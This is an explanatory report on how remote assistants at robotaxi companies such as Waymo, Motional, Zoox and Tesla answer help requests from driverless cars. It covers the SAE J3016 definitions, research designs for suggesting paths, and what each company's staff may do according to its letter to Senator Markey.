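# How Remote Staff Review and Approve Paths for Driverless Robotaxis

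## What is remote assistance, and how does it differ from remote driving?

Remote assistance is help that a person in a distant operations centre gives a driverless vehicle while the vehicle's own software continues to drive. Robotaxi companies use it when a car meets a situation its software cannot resolve. Darcyne Foldenauer, director of the Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium (AVSC), an industry group, described an example in AutoVision News' *AVSC Best Practice Defines Differences Between Remote Assistance & Remote Driving*. Construction equipment blocks the lane, and a road crew has sprayed temporary lines that run onto the shoulder, where cars may not normally drive. The car sends a remote assistant a request with camera images and other sensor data. The assistant reviews the scene and confirms that the car may use the shoulder, and the software then steers along the lines and round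 the equipment.

A remote driver steers and brakes the car in real time from another location, while a remote assistant never does either. Both work at a screen far from the car, so people outside the industry often confuse the two.

### The driving task and the safe stop

Most of the field's vocabulary comes from SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), a standard known as J3016. An automated driving system (ADS) is the hardware and software that can together perform the entire dynamic driving task on a sustained basis. The dynamic driving task is the real-time work of driving: steering, accelerating and braking, watching the road and responding to events on it, planning manoeuvres, and signalling to others with lights and horn. SAE International classifies steering and speed control as operational functions and manoeuvre planning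 as a tactical one. The task excludes strategic choices, such as where to go and when to set off.

The standard has six levels of automation, from 0 to 5, and driverless taxis are Level 4. At that level the ADS drives within set conditions, such as a mapped part of a city in certain weather. If a component fails or the car is about to leave those conditions, the ADS must bring the car to a minimal risk condition, a stable stopped state, without human help. The car may stop in its lane or leave traffic and park. A Level 3 system, by contrast, needs a person who is ready to take over driving after a few seconds' warning.

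So a Level 4 car should not need remote staff to keep it from crashing, but it may need help to start moving again after a safe stop. The ADS can often resume driving by itself, though *Remote Assistance or Remote Driving* (2025) points out that in some situations it cannot, and the car then depends on a supporting system. For example, a taxi parked safely behind a closed lane has met its safety requirement but still has to take its passenger home.

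### The definitions in J3016

Section 3.23 of J3016 defines remote assistance as a remotely located human providing "information or advice to an ADS-equipped vehicle in driverless operation" so that the trip can continue when the ADS meets a situation it cannot manage. SAE International adds that the ADS performs the complete driving task even while it receives help, though the assistant may give it a revised goal or task. Choosing destinations and departure times counts as dispatch, even where the same employee does both jobs.

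Two examples accompany the definition. In the first, a car cannot get past unannounced roadworks, and the remote assistant gives it a new pathway to follow. In the second, a car stops for an object that seems too large to drive over. The assistant sees through the car's cameras that the object is an empty bag and tells the car to proceed.

Section 3.24 of J3016 defines remote driving as a remote driver performing part or all of the driving task in real time, including braking, steering, accelerating and shifting gear. The remote driver also completes the monitoring for hazards and has the authority to overrule the ADS on steering and speed. The remote driver does not have to be far from the car. A person who stands beside a car and holds down a key-fob button while it parks itself is a remote driver under J3016, because that person watches for obstacles, such as a dog, and releases the button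 to stop the car. SAE International avoids the word "teleoperation" because writers use it inconsistently.

Whether someone is assisting or driving remotely therefore depends on who watches for hazards and whose command prevails in a disagreement, not on how much of the route the person supplies. An assistant can draw the whole path around some roadworks and still be assisting, provided that the ADS still does the driving.

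This distinction is somewhat strained, because J3016 lists manoeuvre planning as a driving subtask, and someone who draws a path surely contributes to it. EUCAD's *Remote management operations* (2024), a presentation for a European symposium on automated driving, accordingly classes remote assistance as a tactical function, separate from the operational ones. A proposal drafted at UNECE, the United Nations body that develops international vehicle rules, for its *ADS guidance and interpretation document* similarly uses "remote intervention" to mean support for tactical functions while the ADS performs the entire driving task.

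SAE International can reply that a suggested path is only advice, which the ADS considers as it plans its own motion. The strength of that reply depends on how well the ADS checks the path. J3016 doesn't provide a way to judge those checks, because it assigns roles based on a system's design, not its performance. Whether the law treats a remote assistant as a driver is a separate question.

### What the consortium added

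Companies still saw a need for practical guidance after these definitions were published. In *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*, Interiano (2026) wrote that Aurora, a developer of driverless trucks, led the effort within AVSC to define remote assistance as distinct from direct remote control. The consortium published the resulting 25-page best practice in November 2023. AVSC (2023) describes remote assistance as guidance, suggestions or recommendations "without direct control of the vehicle". The document also covers the events that may trigger a request, the data an assistant may need, and training.

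The consortium's main addition to J3016 is a distinction based on safety. Remote driving is safety-critical because the car may hit something if the remote driver fails to brake. The consortium says remote assistance is not safety-critical, because the vehicle keeps full responsibility for operating safely and assistants have no duty to notice danger and intervene. The British standards body, BSI (2023), makes the same distinction and excludes "any immediate safety critical interventions" from its definition of remote assistance, though it broadens the term to include information for passengers and other road users.

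Philip Koopman, a specialist in autonomous vehicle safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told AutoVision News that frequent requests for help may make a service expensive but are not in themselves a sign of danger. He saw more danger in a car that should request help but does not, because it is "driving confused without realizing it". This seems right, and it limits what remote assistance can contribute to safety, because an assistant who waits for requests cannot help with a mistake that the software has not detected.

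I would be too quick, however, to conclude that the assistant's answers have no bearing on safety.

 

In the empty bag example, the ADS stopped because it could not identify the object, and the assistant told it the bag was empty. If the bag actually holds a concrete block, the ADS may have no independent way to detect the mistake. The consortium's distinction works best when the car's sensors can check the advice, as they can when a suggested path runs into a parked van.

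### From answering a question to taking the wheel

Remote staff help to varying degrees, and the lightest form of help is answering a factual question. Waymo's *Fleet response* (2024) explains that a car approaching an odd arrangement of traffic cones may send staff a request to confirm which lane the cones close. Other requests are even simpler, such as checking whether the cabin is clean.

The next form of assistance is plan approval, in which the ADS proposes a manoeuvre and the assistant accepts or declines it. Motional, a Hyundai-backed robotaxi company, gave an example in its March 2026 letter to US Senator Edward Markey, who had questioned several companies about their remote staff. A car stops because a pick-up area is temporarily blocked, then sends a description of the scene and a proposed plan. The assistant may approve the plan or suggest another, such as two successive lane changes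 to reach the outer lane. Approval takes one click, but the assistant must judge a manoeuvre rather than just report a fact.

Waymo's remote staff can also mark a lane as closed, which changes the car's route indirectly, or request that the car use a particular lane. In the most complex scenes, they can draw a path through the immediate surroundings for the ADS to consider. All of this is remote assistance under J3016, as long as the ADS keeps monitoring the road and can reject their input.

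Commands for a short movement are harder to classify as remote assistance or remote driving. Waymo told Markey about a tool that specially trained staff could use to prompt a stopped car to creep off a fast road at 2 mph, at fixed steering angles. As of February 2026, nobody had used it outside training. Tesla's staff can order a low-speed "nudge" forwards or backwards. In such cases the human sets the direction and perhaps the speed, which looks like a small part of the driving task. Under J3016's criteria, the classification depends largely on whether the ADS still monitors for obstacles during the movement and can stop the car.

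Tesla permits remote driving as a last resort, at no more than 10 mph, according to its letter to Markey. Waymo wrote that it has never used remote driving.

### Other people who support the car

A robotaxi passenger who presses the help button may reach someone who has no say over the car's path. AVSC divides remote operations into interactions with vehicles and interactions with humans, and rider support belongs to the second group. Remote monitoring, which means watching the state of vehicles to find problems, is also separate. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) stresses that the company's assistants answer specific requests and do not continuously watch any car or group of cars.

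When messages to a stopped car can't resolve the problem, roadside crews travel to it and, if necessary, drive it away manually. When remote help fails, Motional keeps the car in its minimal risk condition and may send field staff.

One employee may perform several of these functions. Tesla's remote assistants also speak with riders. Waymo has a senior group, the Event Response Team, whose members deal with collisions, talk to police and arrange towing. Job titles are therefore a poor guide to what someone does. Zoox calls its remote assistants "TeleGuidance tacticians", and Motional told Markey that it uses no "remote assistance operators", only "Remote Vehicle Assistance".

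### Why companies keep remote staff

Engineers can't list in advance every odd situation a car will meet on the street. The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026) reported that Waymo's cars keep meeting unexpected situations for which they have no script. Engineers can still make particular kinds of difficulty less common. Unusual static obstacles accounted for about 90% of Motional's remote interactions in 2022, and by March 2026 the company put the share at about 6%. These percentages don't show how far the total number of requests fell.

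In some scenes, the car also has to interpret what other people intend. On 6 November 2026, a Waymo car on a San Francisco freeway tried to drive around Highway Patrol vehicles that were deliberately holding traffic back, according to the Bulgarian newspaper СЕГА's *Waymo спря безпилотните таксита след инциденти* (2026). Most human drivers would understand the patrol cars' movements as an order to stay behind. A remote assistant can interpret such a scene for the car if the car sends a request.

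When a robotaxi is stranded, somebody must travel to it, the passenger must wait, and a lane may stay blocked. An assistant who resolves the problem from a desk saves the company that trip, which is the main commercial reason for the job.

### From early concepts to the services of late 2026

Remote assistance is older than the taxi services that use it. In January 2017 Nissan presented Seamless Autonomous Mobility, a system developed with NASA that would have a person at a control centre draw a path round an obstruction for a driverless car. SAE International first issued J3016 in 2014 but did not introduce remote assistance and remote driving as distinct functions until the 2021 revision, according to its *SAE Update* (2021). By then Waymo had opened driverless rides to the public around Phoenix.

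Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, was once Waymo's main American rival. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits in October 2023, after one of the company's cars dragged a pedestrian in San Francisco. In December 2024, General Motors announced it would stop funding Cruise's robotaxi business. The remaining companies kept expanding, and in August 2026 the consortium published a second best-practice document, AVSC (2026), on the training of remote assistants and the human factors that affect their performance.

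Waymo runs by far the largest American service. It operated in 15 US cities in early November 2026, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Waymo expands to Torrance, Manhattan Beach and other corners of L.A. County* (2026). The company put its fleet at 3,000 vehicles in February. Only estimates are available for later fleet sizes. *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat?* (Herger, 2026) cites Bloomberg's figures of more than 1,200 cars in San Francisco, 900 in Los Angeles and 500 in Phoenix. The ten largest city fleets it lists total at least 3,600 cars.

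Ridership has grown faster than one might expect from the list of cities. Waymo provided about 50,000 paid rides a week in May 2024 and reported more than 500,000 a week in 2026, according to UA.News' *Waymo opens robotaxi access to teens in six US cities*. California alone accounted for 1,528,823 driverless rides in September 2026, according to state data reported in Hubbard's (2026) *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*. In November, though, Waymo suspended paid motorway rides in all its markets after California barred its driverless cars from the state's freeways.

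Motional began offering paid driverless rides through Uber in Las Vegas on 2 December 2026, with about 24 vehicles, according to BOL News' *Hyundai-backed Motional launches its first driverless Uber robotaxi service in Las Vegas*. Waymo had entered the city in September, and Zoox had joined Uber's platform in November. Tesla says its Austin service began in June 2025, although an employee sat in the passenger seat on early rides. Neither Tesla nor Zoox stated a fleet size in its letter to Markey. In China, Baidu's Apollo Go, Pony.ai and WeRide were running driverless taxis by 2025.

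Nuro, Lucid and Uber are developing a robotaxi service that uses Nuro's ADS and is not yet open to the public. The companies started driverless tests in the San Francisco Bay Area in November 2026 and plan to carry paying passengers in the first quarter of 2027, according to Engadget's *Uber and Lucid start testing fully driverless rides for their robotaxis*.

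## What happens between a car's request for help and its next move?

When a car requests help, it sends a question with sensor data to a person, who reads the scene and answers. The ADS then tests the answer before it moves the car. The exchange is usually over within seconds. Robotaxi companies describe these steps similarly, but they do not publish the planning software that turns an answer into motion. University engineers have published several designs detailed enough to show how such software could work.

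### What prompts a request

Sometimes the ADS requests help because it finds no way forward. But Waymo wrote in its letter to Markey that its ADS also contacts remote staff when more context might help, "even if the ADS can confidently proceed". Waymo calls this a safety redundancy. A high number of requests therefore would not show that the cars are often stuck. Waymo makes the same argument, though it treats the number as a trade secret.

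Staff at May Mobility, a Michigan company that runs driverless vehicles, approve or suggest driving choices that may take a vehicle outside its pre-approved behaviour. A vehicle may therefore need to request approval even when its software has a workable way past an obstacle. Motional's cars respond to unusual traffic controls by stopping safely and then sending a request. At Tesla, a rider can also start a request.

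In *Evaluation of Teleoperation Concepts to solve Automated Vehicle Disengagements*, Brecht, Gehrke and colleagues (2024) drew on reports that developers filed with California's Department of Motor Vehicles for December 2020 to November 2021. These covered 2,629 disengagements, occasions when the automated system switched off. The technical causes included problems with object detection (708 cases), path planning (669) and the car's estimate of its own position (294). Brecht and colleagues judged that a remote person could in principle resolve such cases, but not a failed actuator or a general software fault. The reports covered test cars, so the figures show where the software struggled but don't measure how often a robotaxi now requests help.

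Object detection will probably stay on the list because of a trade-off that Feiler and Diermeyer explained in their 2021 paper, *The Perception Modification Concept to Free the Path of An Automated Vehicle*. Detection software gives each possible object a confidence score, and the car treats the object as real if the score is above a threshold set by engineers. A low threshold makes the car detect obstacles that aren't there, but raising it makes the car more likely to miss real ones. A missed obstacle can cause a crash, so engineers have to accept that the car will sometimes stop for nothing. It may also stop for harmless things it cannot classify, such as packaging, small branches or a steaming gully cover.

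### What the car does while it waits

Waymo's ADS keeps driving during the exchange. Waymo told Markey that the ADS resolves a "vast majority" of its requests before a person answers. For example, a van that blocked the lane may pull away, or the car may get a better view. The claim is plausible for a system that sends requests early and freely, but Waymo gave no figure, and the requests that people do answer are presumably the harder ones.

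Research designs usually start with the car in a worse position. Brecht and colleagues assume that it has already reached a minimal risk condition and cannot continue its trip alone. Motional's practice seems closer to this assumption, since most of its interactions happen while the car is stationary or moving very slowly.

A car should not become less safe when it gets no answer. Interiano wrote that if an Aurora truck gets no reply, it carries out a safe manoeuvre, such as pulling off the freeway. If the connection fails during a session, Motional's car moves to a safe position or stays in one. Waymo says its cars can keep driving until they find a suitable place to pull over.

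### From the queue to the console

Waymo's system matches a request only with a free assistant who has passed a certification test for that type of request. Assistants can open only the tools they have qualified to use, so someone who may check whether a cabin is clean might not be able to suggest a path. Tesla's software also assigns cars to staff from a queue, and Tesla told Markey that staff do not connect to vehicles at will.

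The assistant has not been following the car, so the console must provide context quickly. Waymo says its console shows live video from the exterior cameras and a three-dimensional picture of what the car has detected. The assistant can rewind the feeds to see how the situation arose. Zoox's tool also includes sound and shows the ADS's planned actions. Motional gives its staff only the exterior camera and sensor feeds, with no images or sound from the cabin.

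Assistants need to see the detected objects as well as the video, because a mismatch between the two may explain why the car stopped. Feiler and Diermeyer built a console that projects the camera images onto a sphere around a model of the car. It draws detected objects in blue, laser reflections as red points and the planned trajectory as white lines. Red rectangles mark the filled cells of an occupancy grid, a map that divides the ground into small squares and records which contain something. An assistant who sees a blue shape where the video shows bare road can tell that the detector has probably made a mistake. The images take a fraction of a second to arrive, so the assistant always sees a slightly outdated scene.

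### Three kinds of answer

The assistant may supply a fact, approve or decline a plan, or suggest a path. These answers leave different amounts of work to the software. If the assistant reports that a row of cones closes the left lane, the ADS must still work out how to respond. An approval lets the ADS carry out a manoeuvre it has already worked out. A suggested path is one that the ADS had not planned, or had ranked below its first choice.

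*User Interface for Recommending Remote Assistance Actions* (Winter and Nihalani, 2025), a European patent application by two Waymo inventors, describes a console that combines approval with path suggestion. The car first sends its location and sensor data. The console's software then picks a screen layout to suit the problem and draws one or more candidate trajectories over the road ahead. Each line shows its manoeuvres in relation to kerbs, lane markings or traffic cones, and its colour can indicate the system's confidence in it. The assistant selects a line, and the console sends the car navigation instructions based on it. The software can also recommend a strategy drawn from routes that other vehicles, including human-driven ones, have used successfully at the same spot. The assistant may approve, reject or modify this strategy.

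The screen can also display predictions for other road users, such as a 90% likelihood that one car will hold its speed and direction, or a 40% likelihood that another will make a particular manoeuvre. Under the inventors' scheme, an assistant could change or suppress a prediction, and the software would redraw the candidate paths to match. If an assistant wrongly removed the prediction that a parked van will pull out, a path past the van would look safer than it is, and the car would need its own unedited prediction to catch the mistake.

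A patent application does not prove that Waymo uses any of this. Applicants try to cover many possible versions of an invention, and this one covers even golf carts and lawn mowers. It also includes operators who are already monitoring a car when a problem arises, although Waymo says its assistants do not do this.

### Where advice enters the software

*Survey on Teleoperation Concepts for Automated Vehicles* (Majstorović, Hoffmann and colleagues, 2022) sorts published teleoperation methods by where a person intervenes in the driving software. It uses the common three-stage model "sense-plan-act". Perception software turns sensor readings into a list of objects and a map of free space. Planning software then chooses a behaviour, a path and a trajectory, which is a path with a speed for each part of it. Control software converts the trajectory into steering, braking and acceleration.

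The survey counts three methods as remote assistance: placing waypoints, choosing among paths the software has computed, and correcting the output of the perception software. *Introducing ROADS* (2025), a comparison of ways to guide automated cars past roadworks, likewise separates direct control of movement from more abstract inputs, such as pointing to a place.

One remote-driving method in the survey, trajectory guidance, closely resembles remote assistance. A person supplies a path and the speeds along it, and the car follows them. In waypoint guidance, which Majstorović and colleagues class as remote assistance, the car uses the person's points as a guide and computes its own trajectory from what it detects. The person may click on the same points in both cases, so the methods differ in whether the car plans the trajectory itself.

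### Waypoints and corridors

In waypoint guidance, the assistant clicks a series of points in a camera image or on a map. Software fits a path through them, and the car's planner follows it as closely as the surroundings allow. The method suits slow connections. NASA used waypoints to guide its Mars rovers, whose operators had to send a whole day's movements in advance. Zoox, Cruise and Motional have all demonstrated versions of waypoint guidance on public roads (Majstorović and Diermeyer, 2023, *Dynamic Collaborative Path Planning for Remote Assistance of Highly-Automated Vehicles*).

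People are not very good at placing waypoints, because they can easily misjudge the size of the car and the space it sweeps as it turns. In *Corridor-Based Shared Autonomy for Teleoperated Driving*, Schitz, Graf and colleagues give an example in which a sensible-looking row of waypoints leads the car into an obstacle. The collision showed up only in a simulation that included the car's shape and steering. An assistant in this position has to keep trying paths until one works.

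Schitz and colleagues propose that the assistant should mark out a permitted corridor and leave the exact path to the car. The assistant sets a few positions and headings, and the software joins them with a smooth centre line and gives the corridor a fixed width. The planner starts from the centre line and adjusts it repeatedly to reduce a cost:

U(ξ) = f_obs(ξ) + λ · f_smooth(ξ)

Here ξ is the path. The first term rises as the car gets closer to obstacles, the second rises as the path becomes less smooth, and λ sets the balance between them. The edges of the corridor are fixed limits, so the planner cannot cross them to find a smoother path.

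The engineers tested the method in a simulation in which several objects blocked the lane and the object detector had missed a pedestrian island. With two inputs, the operator laid a corridor that avoided the island, used the oncoming lane and returned between two obstacles. The corridor's centre line ran through three obstacles, but the planner bent the path around them. The operator's input was essential and had to be accurate, because the planner would have had no reason to avoid the undetected island if the corridor had crossed it.

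### Choosing among computed paths

In interactive path planning, the software generates the options. One version in the survey by Majstorović and colleagues generates many branching paths through the free space, groups similar ones and offers the best path from each group. The person picks one, and the software smooths it and moves it away from obstacles. The person therefore does not have to judge how tightly the car can turn. The early versions did not take the destination into account, so the options did not necessarily lead toward it.

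Majstorović and Diermeyer add a destination and also cover cases where rules block the car. An ADS has an operational design domain, the set of conditions in which its developers allow it to drive. If a stopped lorry fills the lane, the only way past may be across a solid line, which the ADS normally rules out. In this design, the car temporarily relaxes some limits to look for a way through. It may consider bus lanes, parking areas, pavements, unpaved ground and the far side of a solid line, in that order of preference.

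The software compares stretches of road by calculating c = w₁d + w₂/p, where d is the distance, p is a preference score, and the weights w₁ and w₂ determine how much each part counts. If w₁ is 1 and w₂ is 20, c is 35 for a 30-metre route across a parking area with a preference score of 4, and 44 for a 24-metre route along a pavement with a score of 1. The software would recommend the route through the parking area because its c is lower, even though the route is longer.

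When a stretch involves more than one relaxed limit, the published formula adds the scores together, which makes p larger and the cost lower. Taken literally, the formula can therefore give a lower cost to a stretch that breaks two rules than to one of the same length that breaks only one of them. A working system would need to correct this.

The software selects up to three routes, because more might overwhelm the assistant, and converts each into a path that the car can physically drive. A 3D display shows the assistant these paths, highlights the best-scoring one, and lists the limits that each would relax. The car then checks that the assistant's answer is valid. An invalid answer produces an error and another attempt. The car can also abandon the manoeuvre and stop safely at any point.

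Majstorović and Diermeyer hold the assistant accountable for whether relaxing a rule is legal, and the car responsible for driving safely. They tried the design in simulators on fairly simple scenes, such as a stationary obstacle in the lane, but had not yet tested how well people would choose.

### Correcting the detected scene

Feiler and Diermeyer doubt that drawing a path would help a stuck car. A planner normally searches all the free space. If it finds no path where a person can see one, they argue, the perception software has probably put a false obstacle in the way. The car would still detect that obstacle on the path the person draws. The argument is persuasive for phantom obstacles but weaker for solid lines, where the perception software is right and a traffic rule blocks the way.

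Feiler and Diermeyer's own design lets the operator correct the perception software's output before it reaches the planner. The operator draws a polygon on the ground, and the software tags every detection inside it as "ignored". While the car stays still, the console shows how it would drive with the correction. The car sets off when the operator confirms. Feiler and Diermeyer recommend limiting its speed so that the operator has time to withdraw the correction if something unexpected happens. They reported that operators in preliminary simulator tests could resolve the situations the design was meant for, though the simulated car could plan only a straight path. *How to Assist the Perception of Automated Vehicles Remotely* (Kerbl and Diermeyer, 2026) extends the method.

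In perception correction, the car ignores detections in the marked area, so the operator has to supervise that area and withdraw the mark if the ground is no longer drivable. Researchers class this method as remote assistance, but it seems to give the operator a duty to notice danger, which the AVSC says remote assistants do not have.

### Which method suits which problem

Brecht and colleagues asked eight specialists from research and industry to compare three methods of remote driving and three of remote assistance. The specialists watched simulated recordings of five stuck cars and ranked the six methods for each scene. The table shows the ranks they gave the remote assistance methods.

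| Scene | Waypoints | Choice of computed paths | Corrected perception |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phantom object in a one-way street | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Unmapped roadworks | 2 | 3 | 6 |
| Badly parked car at a junction | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| Parked car beside a solid centre line | 4 | 1 (tied) | 1 (tied) |
| Left turn through busy oncoming traffic | 3 | 4 | 6 |

Corrected perception ranked first or last, depending on whether there was a false or misread object to correct. In the left-turn scene, half of the specialists thought it could not work. The specialists rated computed paths the least likely method to create danger if the person made a mistake. Brecht and colleagues left waypoints out of their recommended set because computed paths solve similar problems and scored better on everything except the person's sense of control.

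For the roadworks and the left turn, the specialists gave the highest rating to shared control, a form of remote driving in which a person steers while the software prevents collisions. They favoured remote driving when the scene keeps changing or the car has to negotiate with other road users. These are only the opinions of eight people, who rated the methods without operating any of them, but their reasoning makes sense because an assistant who has already sent an answer generally cannot adjust it as traffic moves. A company that rules out remote driving, as Waymo does, has to leave such scenes to the ADS or send someone to the car.

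### The onboard check

Companies say that the automated driving system (ADS) checks remote advice against current sensor data before acting on it. Motional's ADS evaluates its surroundings as it carries out the advice. May Mobility's can reject, adjust or delay a suggestion. Zoox told Senator Ed Markey that its robotaxi would not act on guidance that conflicts with reality, even if the remote assistant had been looking at outdated images. The research designs describe these checks more precisely.

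The software has to check the whole path for collisions, using the full outline of the car. Schitz and colleagues simplify the calculation by covering the car with three circles. The gap between a circle and an obstacle is the distance from the circle's centre to the obstacle, minus the circle's radius. If a circle has a radius of 1.2 metres and an obstacle lies 1.5 metres from its centre, the gap is 30 centimetres. If the gap is zero or less at any point on the path, the car would collide with the obstacle.

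The path must also stay within the car's kinematic limits, the restrictions on how it can move. A car cannot slide sideways, and its front wheels turn only so far. Majstorović and Diermeyer build their paths from curves that a car can follow, and the control software then refines them to suit the car's dynamics.

Other road users make the check harder because a gap that is clear now may be occupied when the car reaches it. The software has to predict where each person and vehicle will be and compare those positions with where the car will be at the same moment. A path that is unsafe now may be safe five seconds later, in which case the ADS only needs to wait.

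These tests all concern space and time, so a car can pass them and still follow wrong advice about what a scene means, as one car did in a disclosed incident.

Outsiders also cannot easily judge how well the checks work without figures from the companies on how many path suggestions the cars refused and how many bad ones the cars accepted. Waymo says it confirms in every software release that the ADS refuses unsafe suggestions, but its letter includes no results. Waymo also withheld the "specific system boundaries" that Markey requested, calling them confidential.

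### After the answer

A Waymo assistant's interaction with a car typically lasts only seconds. Once the car has advice and proceeds, the assistant returns to what the company calls the "work assignment pool" and waits for a request from another vehicle. This makes good use of the assistant's time, but the assistant may never see how the manoeuvre turns out. In Feiler and Diermeyer's method, the operator cannot move on so soon because they have to keep watching the marked area.

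The ADS may also stop despite the advice if it determines that stopping is safest. Waymo says the car can sometimes resume by itself after such a stop.

### A blocked pick-up lane, worked through

The following example combines a situation from Motional's letter with a complication from a video that Waymo published. The distances and speeds are invented.

A Motional car is in the kerbside lane of a three-lane pick-up area when it meets a temporary barrier. It stops safely and sends a request that describes the scene and proposes waiting until the lane clears. The assistant sees from the cameras that the barrier is unlikely to move soon and that traffic is flowing in the outer lane, so declines to approve the wait and suggests two successive lane changes instead.

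The ADS tests the first lane change. The car has enough room to steer round the barrier, and the middle lane beside it is empty. But just after the assistant sends the suggestion, a cyclist appears in the middle lane, 20 metres behind the car and riding at 5 metres per second. The cyclist will draw level in four seconds, and the car needs about six seconds to complete the lane change from a standstill. The two would collide, so the ADS keeps the car where it is. The assistant doesn't have to notice the cyclist or cancel the suggestion.

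Waymo's video shows the same kind of delay. According to a footnote in Waymo's letter, the ADS delayed taking a suggested route because it had detected a cyclist who would soon be in the way. When the road cleared, the car backed up to create space. The remote assistant then proposed merging back onto the road, and the car did. The exchange took more than one piece of advice, so it may have lasted longer than the typical few seconds.

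In the pick-up area, the ADS repeats its tests after the cyclist passes, since other things may have changed. If a taxi has pulled up close behind, for example, the car can no longer reverse to make room. Here the way is still clear, so the car moves into the middle lane.

The ADS has to check the outer lane before the second lane change, because the assistant's suggestion is now several seconds old and does not reflect current traffic there. A van is coming up quickly, so the ADS lets it pass before changing lanes and driving out of the pick-up area. If the outer lane had become blocked too, the car would have stopped again and sent a new request, possibly to a different assistant.

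## What may remote staff do at each company?

Tesla lets its remote staff drive a car in rare cases, while six other American companies say theirs may only advise. All seven described their operations in letters to Senator Edward J. Markey in February and March 2026. The table draws on those letters and, for some licence rules, on *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026), a report by Markey's office that compares the letters.

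| Company | Most that remote staff may do | Sites | Driving licence | Shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | Suggest a path; US specialists may prompt a 2 mph creep | Arizona, Michigan, two Philippine cities | US or Philippine | About 9 hours |
| Zoox | Suggest a path | Several US centres | US | No figure |
| Motional | Approve the car's plan or suggest another | Las Vegas | US, with a few exceptions | No figure |
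| May Mobility | Approve or suggest choices outside pre-approved behaviour | Ann Arbor, Michigan | US | 7 hours 45 minutes |
| Nuro | Give "limited, structured input" | US centres | US | No figure |
| Tesla | Drive the car at up to 10 mph | Austin and Palo Alto | US, for at least three years | About 7.5 hours at the desk |
| Aurora (trucks) | Give information or advice | Coppell, Texas, and Pittsburgh | US | 12 hours |

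These are the companies' own descriptions, and only Waymo's letter reports an outside audit of the work.

### Staff who may only advise

At Waymo, what an assistant may do depends on location as well as certification. The senior Event Response Team works only in the United States. According to Waymo's letter to Markey, its overseas assistants do not handle the most complex urgent tasks.

Zoox's TeleGuidance tacticians may assess a scene for the car or suggest a path. Zoox wrote that TeleGuidance "monitors the robotaxis in our fleet", whereas Waymo says its assistants do not monitor cars. The difference may be smaller than it sounds, because Zoox also wrote that tacticians don't get involved until a car sends a request. Perhaps they watch the status of the fleet and not the video from each car, but Zoox didn't explain this in its letter.

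May Mobility's remote staff have no access to the steering or brakes, but they can approve choices outside the vehicle's pre-approved behaviour. This is a considerable power because each approval removes a limit that engineers had set, though the ADS must still validate the choice. May Mobility did not list the kinds of exception its staff may approve.

Nuro gave the least detail. Its assistants help resolve "unusual or ambiguous situations" within strict boundaries, but its letter contains no example of a request or an answer. Aurora's specialists advise driverless trucks about problems such as an unusual road closure, and Interiano compared them to the dispatchers who already advise human truckers.

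### How the work changed at Motional

Motional's assistants may approve or replace the car's plans. They may also direct the car to move or to stop safely while they assess an emergency scene or an unusual stretch of road.

In its letter, Motional says the share of static obstacles fell from about 90% to about 6% because its cars got better at changing lanes and avoiding obstacles in other ways. The assistants' work may also have contributed, because Motional can train the software on the paths they have reviewed, together with the car's sensor data.

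The share could have fallen this far whether the total number of requests dropped sharply or stayed the same. Suppose the cars sent 100 requests over a given distance in 2022, 90 of them about static obstacles. If the other 10 stayed constant, obstacle requests must have fallen to fewer than one over the same distance for their share to reach 6%, and the total to about 11. If the total stayed at 100, the other kinds of request must have grown from 10 to 94. Motional published no totals, so outsiders can't tell which is closer to the truth.

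In either case, the typical request has changed. Motional did not break down the remaining 94%, but the examples in its letter include temporary traffic controls, congested pick-up areas and emergency scenes. These require an assistant to interpret the scene, which is harder than finding a way round a stationary object. The figures also predate Motional's paid driverless service, which may produce a different mix of requests.

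### Moving a stopped car

Waymo allows only specialists in its Event Response Team to use its tool for moving a car at 2 mph. They could use it to get a stopped car fully onto the shoulder. At that speed, a car covers about 9 metres in 10 seconds. Waymo reports no use of the tool outside training and does not state in its letter whether the ADS would stop the car for an obstacle while the tool is in use.

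Tesla's staff have much wider powers. Besides nudging a car, they may change its path or destination, lock and unlock its doors and reboot its systems. If all of that fails, they may take direct control. Tesla allows direct control because a remote operator can move a badly placed car at once, without waiting for a field worker or the emergency services.

The ADS must grant access before staff can control a car directly, and software checks the connection and the car's condition before it accepts commands. Tesla wrote in one answer that staff may take control only at 2 mph or less, and in another that direct input may begin only when the car is stationary. Kinetic energy rises with the square of speed, so a car driven at Tesla's 10 mph limit has 25 times the energy it would have at the speed of Waymo's tool.

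Tesla's remote operators have driven its cars on public roads. In January 2026, one drove a car into a construction barricade at about 9 mph, according to Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis*. Walford (2026), in *Autonomous & Self Driving Vehicle News*, noted that Tesla later filed another report classed as a remote operator collision. The car that hit the barricade was within the speed limit Tesla described. That limit makes a collision less violent, but the operator still has to see what is in front of the car.

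### Cruise and the Chinese services

Cruise closed before Markey wrote to the industry. It had demonstrated waypoint guidance on public roads, so its staff could at least suggest a path. *Avec les manutentionnaires de robotaxis* (Guillaud, 2026) summarises a New York Times investigation and reports that Cruise had 1.5 support workers per car, with help every 2 to 5 kilometres. These figures are second-hand, and the distances may originally have been in miles. They also don't separate confirmations from suggested paths.

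The evidence about Chinese companies is even weaker. In *Waymo's Remote Assistance Isn't Scandalous*, Miller (2026) wrote that Baidu Apollo Go and WeRide use remote operators who can drive the cars, but he cited no source. Waymo told Markey that other US and Chinese companies use teleoperation, but it named none of them in the text and had an obvious interest in contrasting their practice with its own.

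Neither account specifies when an operator may take over, how fast the car may then go or whether its software can still brake. Those details matter because a company may permit remote driving and still handle most requests by giving the car advice, as Tesla's example shows. Remote driving at Apollo Go and WeRide is therefore plausible but unconfirmed. Neither Miller nor Waymo mentions Pony.ai.

### Hiring and training

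Tesla and Aurora employ their remote staff directly, and May Mobility describes its assistants as employees. Waymo oversees its Philippine centres through vendors, whose supervisors support the assistants during shifts and work with Waymo's managers to check the quality of the assistants' work. Waymo did not specify in its letter who employs its American assistants, and Zoox, Motional and Nuro did not directly address who employs theirs.

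All seven companies require a driving licence as a rule, even though only Tesla's staff may drive. One reason, according to Interiano, is that a licence lets Aurora check an applicant's driving record and reject people with serious offences. Aurora wants at least five years of driving history, and Waymo wants five years without violations. Motional exempts a few assistants who cannot obtain a licence because of a physical disability, according to the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey. This exception seems reasonable for an advisory job, because someone who cannot operate pedals may still know the rules of the road well.

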